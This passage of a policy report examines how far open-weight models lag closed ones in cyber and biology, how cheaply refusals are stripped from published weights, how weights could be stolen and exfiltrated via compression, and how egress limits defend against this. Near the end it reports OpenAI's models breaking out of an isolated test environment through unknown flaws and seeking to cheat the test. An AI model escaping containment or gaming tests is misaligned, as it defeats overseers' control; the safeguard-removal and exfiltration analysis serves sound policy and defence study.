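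AISI warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

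Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, covered much of that distance. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160 on the cyber index, against 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

Epoch counted back from October, when it published that figure, but Z.ai had released the weights on 18 August. The first closed model to score at least 160 seems to have been Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The release-day method gives a lag of 133 days, or a little over four months. This puts Epoch's result close to AISI's for short tasks, although the two headline figures are further apart. Epoch's result is rough because only a few points separate these models and some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

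Benchmark results also conflict for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, but trailed it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's engine into working attacks. ExploitBench is the better guide, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest meaningful score on CyberGym, so a small lead there means little.

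Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview. The two organisations ran the test differently, but the scores support the conclusion of Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted this. Z.ai is more modest and acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

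### No figure for biology

No comparable public estimate seems to exist for biology, although help with making a biological weapon is a standard example of a capability that rules are meant to keep closed. The biology section of CAISI's assessment measures how often GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, which is evidence of its willingness to help but little evidence of its ability.

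The closest thing to a measure of ability in CAISI's results is GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Opus 4.8, so the lag in written scientific knowledge may be very short. But the leading models all score above 90%, which makes them hard to tell apart, and answering exam questions is very different from guiding somebody through laboratory work. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Any estimate of how long the premise will hold for biology is currently a guess.

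### The example of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On Raschka's index, it was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score of 323, but no closed model reached K3.1 Pro's 337 until Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September. Fable 5 therefore scored at least 323 but less than 337. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so within 148 days of Fable 5's release, an open-weight model had passed it in general ability.

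K3.1 Pro's official lag is much shorter, at 64 days, because it caught up with Fable 5.1 as well as Fable 5, and the release-day method counts only from the later model. That figure would have badly misled a regulator who wanted to know how long Fable 5's level of capability would be available only in closed models.

Results for the same model differ on other tests. Kimi K3 already scored higher than Fable 5 on the coding and research tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights at the end of July, according to AISI. That was about seven weeks after Fable 5's release. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they consider benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real work.

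The lag is also longer if it is measured from when the developer first has the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Cloutier and colleagues consider whether Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If so, Anthropic had this level of ability for 262 days, almost nine months, before K3.1 Pro's weights were public. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimates of the lag may be too short. The months before release could matter for safety because a developer can use them to test a model and warn others, but a regulator benefits only if the developer reports what it has.

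None of these comparisons shows that K3.1 Pro is as good at cyberattacks as Fable 5's underlying model. A general index averages many abilities, so a model can catch up by improving at mathematics or office work while its cyber ability hardly changes.

An overall measure can also overstate how far open-weight models lag in a particular ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February in cyber ability but only one from December overall. KrASIA reports that Z.ai then raised the model's ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% by training the same base model further, while its score on another test of agents, Agents' Last Exam, rose only from 24 to 29.

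Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. When Epoch compared models in October, no open-weight model had reached even Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. K3.1 Pro's weights came out a few weeks later, so that comparison doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up.

### When the premise expires

For a fixed capability, such as building a working attack on a browser, the premise has an expiry date. Let *T*c be the date on which a closed model first has the capability and *T*o the date on which an open-weight model does. Between those dates, a government can control the capability through the developers of closed models. If a rule takes effect *d* months after *T*c, it can rely on the premise for

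*T*o − *T*c − *d* months.

Suppose the lag is seven months, the longest in AISI's recent range, and officials need five months to notice the capability, write a rule and bring it into force. The rule works as intended for two months. If the lag is four months, the weights are public before the rule starts. Legislatures usually take longer than five months. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect about a year after the governor signed it, which is longer than any of the recent lags, including those on private tests.

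Such a rule can still work. If it is in place before anyone has the capability, *d* is zero or less and the rule has the whole lag in which to work. That favours rules that name a capability in advance and take effect as soon as a model passes a test for it.

A rule about the strongest models does not expire in this way as long as the leaders keep those models closed, because the models it covers change. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the leading closed models scored 169 on Epoch's general index. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Fable 5.2. But as the leaders move ahead, a rule of this kind gradually stops covering older capabilities that are still dangerous, such as an open-weight model's ability to break into a hospital's network.

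The expiry date is a forecast based on past releases, and it depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai began to keep their best models closed, as Alibaba and Meta have sometimes done, the lag could lengthen sharply. A future breakthrough could also be harder to copy than Mythos Preview's. How much developers can shorten the lag by training on a closed model's answers is a separate question.

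The relevant lag also depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A rule about finding individual flaws should probably be based on a lag of about four months. For a rule about complete attacks on a network, AISI's evidence points to almost seven months, and perhaps longer if the network has active defenders.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar models without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way after April by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But fixes protect people only once they install them, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay before installation.

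## Do a model's safeguards survive publication of its weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can influence how people use the model only through the training it has already done. If that training held, a downloaded model would still refuse to help attackers. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that anyone with moderate skill and a few thousand dollars can remove the refusals, and that people who customise a model for ordinary reasons may weaken them without noticing.

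### Safeguards around the model and inside it

Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring systems.

The UK's AISI found that refusals by the open-weight models it tested did little to stop its testers, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to take a program apart, but it complied when the testers asked again.

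Refusals are weak because developers add them after a model has learned most of what it knows. The model gains that knowledge during pretraining, when it processes trillions of words of text, and learns to refuse in a much shorter stage of fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the argument that fine-tuning mostly puts a "wrapper" around existing abilities. If so, someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything, because the knowledge is still there.

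### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They then simulated the attack by applying OpenAI's best training methods to a nearly finished version of the model.

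They first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests, and this kind of training could leave general ability intact. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

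The biology version of gpt-oss improved a lot. On a written test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model.

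The cybersecurity version hardly improved, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking challenges, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from these results that the altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. So OpenAI's case for publishing depended on the underlying model being too weak to do much harm, rather than on the safeguards, which its own researchers had removed.

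Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their training data was small and their tools were simple. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, though a determined attacker might. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated the worst those models could do. If anything, this made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

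Two other limits matter more for regulators. Wallace and colleagues point out that each new open-weight model may add only a little to what previous ones could do. A series of such releases could still cross the threshold without any single one looking reckless. The study also measured what an attacker could do in August 2025, but the weights will still be available when training methods and tools are much better. In February 2026, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

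### The price of removing refusals

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's argument about weak underlying abilities no longer applied to the strongest open-weight models, at least in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that misleading GLM-5.3 about the purpose of the task worked 64% of the time, while the same approach failed on Claude. Two other methods worked 92% and 100% of the time, but they require more control over the model than Anthropic gives users of Claude.

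The most thorough method, removing the refusals from the weights, took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400. It cut the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of ability on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200.

Most attackers face an even lower barrier, because one person can remove the refusals and upload the modified model for everyone else. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

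As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in showing that open weights are unsafe. Its claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" seems a little unfair, since Z.ai says it held back the weights after the launch to finish safety testing and strengthen the model. But Wallace and colleagues had easily removed the refusals from an OpenAI model, so the problem is not unique to Z.ai. The US government's CAISI, which has no product to sell, called the earlier GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

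Closed models' safeguards also fail, but the developer can repair them for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Z.ai can't repair the safeguards in the altered copies of GLM-5.3.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Many companies fine-tune open-weight models for harmless reasons, such as making them write in the house style or sort insurance claims. This training can also weaken a model's refusals, perhaps because they are only a thin layer over its abilities. In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless, widely used instruction datasets. Both models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training meant to have that effect. Those models are old, and the effect may be quite different in size in current ones.

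Wallace and colleagues note that training a model in general science or cybersecurity may also make it better at harmful tasks as a by-product.

A developer that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can keep its filters on the customised version and retest it. With a downloaded model, the customer would have to do both, and a company that adapts a model to sort insurance claims has little reason to check whether the model will now explain how to make a nerve agent.

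### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried, with poor results, to train models so that later fine-tuning won't bring back a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, often fewer. (A step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) One well-known method also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A year later, Casper and colleagues still listed resistance to tampering among the field's open technical problems.

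### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained some on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology, using a list of keywords followed in some cases by a small AI classifier. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

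The filtered models did much worse on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, but no worse on unrelated tests. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

That is a real improvement, but a small one in dollar terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the chip time for ten thousand steps on a model of this size at about $50, and the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

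Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically publish the weights of these models, which could help someone design a dangerous virus. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Performance on other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $80.

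The formula for training compute gives about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations for pretraining a model with 3 billion weights on 315 billion tokens, so reversing the filter took less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining. It would take more compute for a frontier model because each training step does. In the protein models, the share of training needed also rose with size, although an earlier study of GPT-2 models found otherwise.

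Money is therefore not much of an obstacle, and the remaining protection comes mainly from the attacker having to find and assemble the data the developer removed. That may well stop a novice, whom most biological safeguards are meant to stop, but it would do much less against a state laboratory.

Filtering also fails if the attacker can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects helped against this, but none of the defences they tried held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

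*Deep Ignorance* may also have measured something other than missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-expressed some of its models' weights without changing what the models do. Under one limited kind of attack, this alone made an unfiltered model slower to recover than a filtered one. How quickly a model relearns a subject therefore depends partly on how the attack interacts with the weights, and a developer who tests only one attack can't rule out a faster one.

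*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the best recent result. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also actively suppressed a subject during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone to restore a 1-billion-weight model's normal performance on medical texts. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, reversing the safeguard would cost $1,000 instead of about $50. The result is still encouraging, because the factor matters more than the price of attacking a small model, and collecting 20 times as much hazardous text could be very difficult.

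| Safeguard | Where researchers tested it | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters, monitoring and account checks | Not part of the weights | Absent from a downloaded copy unless the user adds them |
| Trained refusals | GLM-5.3, by Fasano and colleagues | About $4,400 to remove, or $1,200 for a practised team |
| Training to resist tampering | Various models, reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues | Several hundred steps or fewer |
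| Filtered training data | Language models with 6.9 billion weights, by O'Brien and colleagues | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 with suitable data |
| Filtered training data | Protein models with up to 3 billion weights, by Maiwald and colleagues | Up to about $80 with the missing data |
| Filtering plus suppression | Language model with 1 billion weights, by Glarou and Jaggi | Over 20 times as much data as after filtering alone |

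Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost more than reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* only because GLM-5.3 is much larger, so the prices in the table don't rank the safeguards by how hard they are to remove.

Developers also have to filter thoroughly. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as the similar o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Thorough filtering withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from terrorists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer the filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. An open-weight developer can publish the filtered version but must keep the complete one closed.

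Filtering training data seems least suited to preventing cyberattacks, where open-weight models are already most worrying. Exploiting flaws in a browser takes mostly the same knowledge as finding and repairing them, and no developer will remove programming from the training data.

### What published models can do in tests

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches its 200 million users. The code reveals where the flaw is, so a skilled attacker can work backwards from it and attack people who don't have the update yet. Until recently, this took expertise that few people had.

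*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public at the time. The model succeeded with all six, each time producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

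The price of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have to do some of this too, though only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

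The testers did not have to remove any safeguards for this test. They described the task as a security exercise, the model did not refuse, and none of the companies hosting it, including Z.ai, objected. Code written to test a browser's defences looks much like code written to break them. Better refusals would therefore help less here than with a request for a nerve agent, unless the host was willing to turn away many honest security researchers.

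Anthropic had already found a similar ability in a closed model, Mythos Preview, which could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

Other tests support this finding. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Vonk describes one of Anthropic's sessions, in which GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and built a web page that exploited them within a day, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher.

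Attempts are also cheap to repeat. The Decoder reports that one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed worst of these models, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

All of this happened in settings the testers had built, mostly with no one defending the target. The evidence in biology is weaker still, because it consists largely of written tests.

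### What people have done with them

According to Lambert, cited by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators who find a break-in usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

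Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of it comes from AI companies' analyses of misuse on their own services, which can't cover downloaded models. So even if attackers used open and closed models equally, most documented cases would involve closed ones.

A few cases do involve open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug that sent instructions to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a company could have cut off access. Qwen also contributed little, since a competent hacker could have written the same commands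 in advance.

The clearest harm so far has come from image models, which are far less capable than frontier models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum, a count that leaves out any images never posted. Offenders were making such images with openly available models on their own computers, where no company's filter could stop them.

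## How secure are closed weights against theft?

A stolen copy of a closed model would be as hard to control as a published one. Keeping control of the weights therefore depends on computer security as well as on the decision not to publish. Outsiders know much less about developers' security than about their releases.

### A secret that has to stay online

Weights are an unusual secret because one set of files holds the result of the whole training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that reproducing a frontier model requires the chips, the data and the training methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than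 half a cent per thousand tokens.

The size of the weight files makes them harder to steal. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not a trillion numbers. Most employees who use the weights also don't need to read them directly, so a company can give them access through software that runs the model without letting anyone copy the weights.

The weights have to be on machines that answer requests from the internet. A model with 1.8 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 3.6 terabytes and fills the memory of 45 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A developer that served it with 100,000 such chips would have more than 2,000 copies running at once. Further copies would exist for research and internal use, and sometimes on customers' own premises. Anthropic told the court in April that it can't see what happens to Claude in the Pentagon's classified networks. If so, the safety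 of those copies depends on the Pentagon's security.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the vocabulary of the RAND study, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
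- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten second copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model through its outputs
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on them
- physical access, from planted devices to military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, extorting or planting employees

RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets, though not necessarily AI companies. Many of the routes are independent of each other, so excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed employee.

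The study then defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
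| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. Leading states can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state could well give top priority to stealing a model that can find flaws in every major browser.

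RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching that level would require equipment that nobody had yet developed, and probably help from national security agencies. The experts agreed closely about the first two levels but much less about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

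The levels are useful for comparing promises, but RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still have a vulnerability that a criminal group finds.

### What developers say they can stop

Leading developers have been fairly open about which attackers they do not expect to stop. The security standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's standard seems to have fallen short of that level in this important respect.

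Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and don't describe the company's current security. SL2 is surprisingly modest for a model that could help with such weapons, since it isn't meant to stop a determined crime syndicate.

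After its models broke into its own research systems in July 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which promises more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over who and what can reach the weights. It doesn't name a security level or the attackers that the new measures are meant to stop.

None of these statements claims protection against a state that makes stealing the weights a priority. Outsiders can't easily check the more limited claims, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to specify which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop, so regulators can at least see which attackers it isn't meant to stop.

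In a later study, RAND extended the security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient. The study suggests that most frontier developers may already take the measures the lower levels require. It also finds insights harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across many people and documents. A rival that steals insights still has to pay for its own training run, but it can then build a series of models, rather than having only the one it would get by stealing weights. That would weaken the developer's exclusivity even if it kept control of every weight file.

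### How long it takes to move a model out

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get several terabytes out without anyone noticing. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, study this last stage. They assume that the intruder already has unencrypted weights and can remove them only over the network. The time this takes is

days needed = (file size ÷ compression) ÷ data moved out per day.

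Their example is the 3.6-terabyte model described above, which they chose to resemble GPT-4. They estimate how much data an intruder could move out each day while trying to stay hidden in the service's ordinary traffic. The amount depends heavily on what the service sends its customers, because pictures and sound take up far more data than text. For a service that sends text and images, their assumptions give about 30.6 gigabytes a day. At that rate, moving out the uncompressed model would take about 118 days (3,600 ÷ 30.6).

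| What the service sends | Data moved out per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 32-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 9 hours | 4 hours |

Developers often compress a model two- to fourfold to run it more cheaply. They seldom go much further, because the compressed model still has to work well at full speed. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could therefore compress a model 16- to 100-fold, which would shorten the theft from months to days.

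The evidence is reasonable for 16-fold compression but thin for 100-fold. Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, or about 14-fold. After repair training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 28-fold compression it fell to 48.4%. A larger model with 7 billion weights, compressed about 11-fold and given less repair training, dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%. The 100-fold figure comes from measuring how closely the weights of Llama 3 70B could be reconstructed, without testing whether the reconstructed model still worked.

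Larger models did seem easier to compress by that measure, so a frontier model might tolerate compression that would ruin a small one. But the conclusion holds without the higher figure, because 14-fold compression already cuts the time needed for the theft in the text-and-images case from 118 days to eight and a half.

How much the saved time matters depends on how well the developer can detect a theft. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which means the developer would catch the uncompressed, 118-day theft only 11% of the time. The thief would probably succeed even without compression. If the daily chance were 2%, the uncompressed theft would succeed about 9% of the time (0.98¹¹⁸) and the four-day compressed theft about 92% of the time. Compression therefore does the most damage to developers with fairly good monitoring, who would otherwise have had time to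 notice a slow theft.

The model leaves out some factors that would help the defender. It assumes a fixed daily chance of detection, although moving more data should make an intruder easier to spot, and it ignores the computing work that compression requires on the developer's own machines. It also doesn't cover an insider who bypasses the network by carrying the files out on a drive.

### Limits on outgoing data

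Given the table, an obvious defence is to restrict how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The restriction therefore works even against attacks that the defender hasn't thought of, which few security measures do. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way.

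A limit on outgoing data must leave room for customers' answers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, for a total of 3 terabytes a day. That is almost the size of the model. A limit set just above this would force a thief to choose between speed and secrecy, though it would not stop a theft by itself. A thief who used most of the allowance would crowd out customers' answers, while one who used 1% of it would need 120 days, or about a week if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

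Text is very compressible, however, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that developers can therefore set much stricter limits. If a developer compressed its answers tenfold before they left the protected machines, it could cut the limit to 300 gigabytes a day, and the thief who used 1% would need 75 days instead of a week. The paper also proposes keeping the strongest model behind a weaker one, which would write the text and ask the stronger model short questions that it could answer in only a few bits. The limit could then be extremely tight, but users would get only part of the stronger model's help.

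A service that sends images and voice can protect itself in a similar way. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the language model's machines. In their example, this moves the developer from the bottom row of the table to the top.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the service. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, so that even someone who controls the server can't read them. It wasn't yet ready for this use in mid-2024.

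Brown and colleagues tested three further defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Making the weights harder to compress. Extra training raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- Rearranging the weights at intervals, in ways that don't change what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this cheaply for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model was much harder.
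- Adding a forensic watermark, a hidden code that records when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model.

They favour the watermark because it is cheap and worked well, although they didn't test whether somebody could remove it deliberately. It can't prevent a theft, but it can help the developer find out which data centre the copy came from, and possibly sue. This works only after somebody has obtained the stolen weights and examined them, and a state that keeps its copy in its own data centre won't let anyone do that.

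### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak of model weights did not involve a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave copies to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in the same way. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said the leaked copy was watermarked. RAND treats at least one of these leaks, and possibly both, as the irreversible loss of a model that was among the best of its day.

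Both developers lost control of their weights through people they had chosen to give them to. The leaks are therefore strong evidence about the security of giving copies to selected partners, but weak evidence about the security of a company that gives its weights to nobody. A developer that wants to give security teams early access to a model should do it through a hosted service if it can.

Intruders have also stolen weights, though not from a frontier developer. In October 2022, intruders took code and models from NovelAI, a small American company that sold AI storytelling and image generation, and its private image model soon circulated online.

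Most AI theft cases that have reached court concern secrets other than model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China. He began in May 2022, and Google discovered it in late 2023. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files about its model Grok before leaving for OpenAI. Neither case depends on stolen weights, but Ding's shows that an insider could copy valuable AI secrets for about a year without being caught, even at a company with a very strong security team.

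No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by early December 2026.

### The break-in by OpenAI's own models

RAND considered only human attackers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them on a set of hacking problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and attributed it to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, both running with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI ran internally, then looked for ways to cheat on the test.

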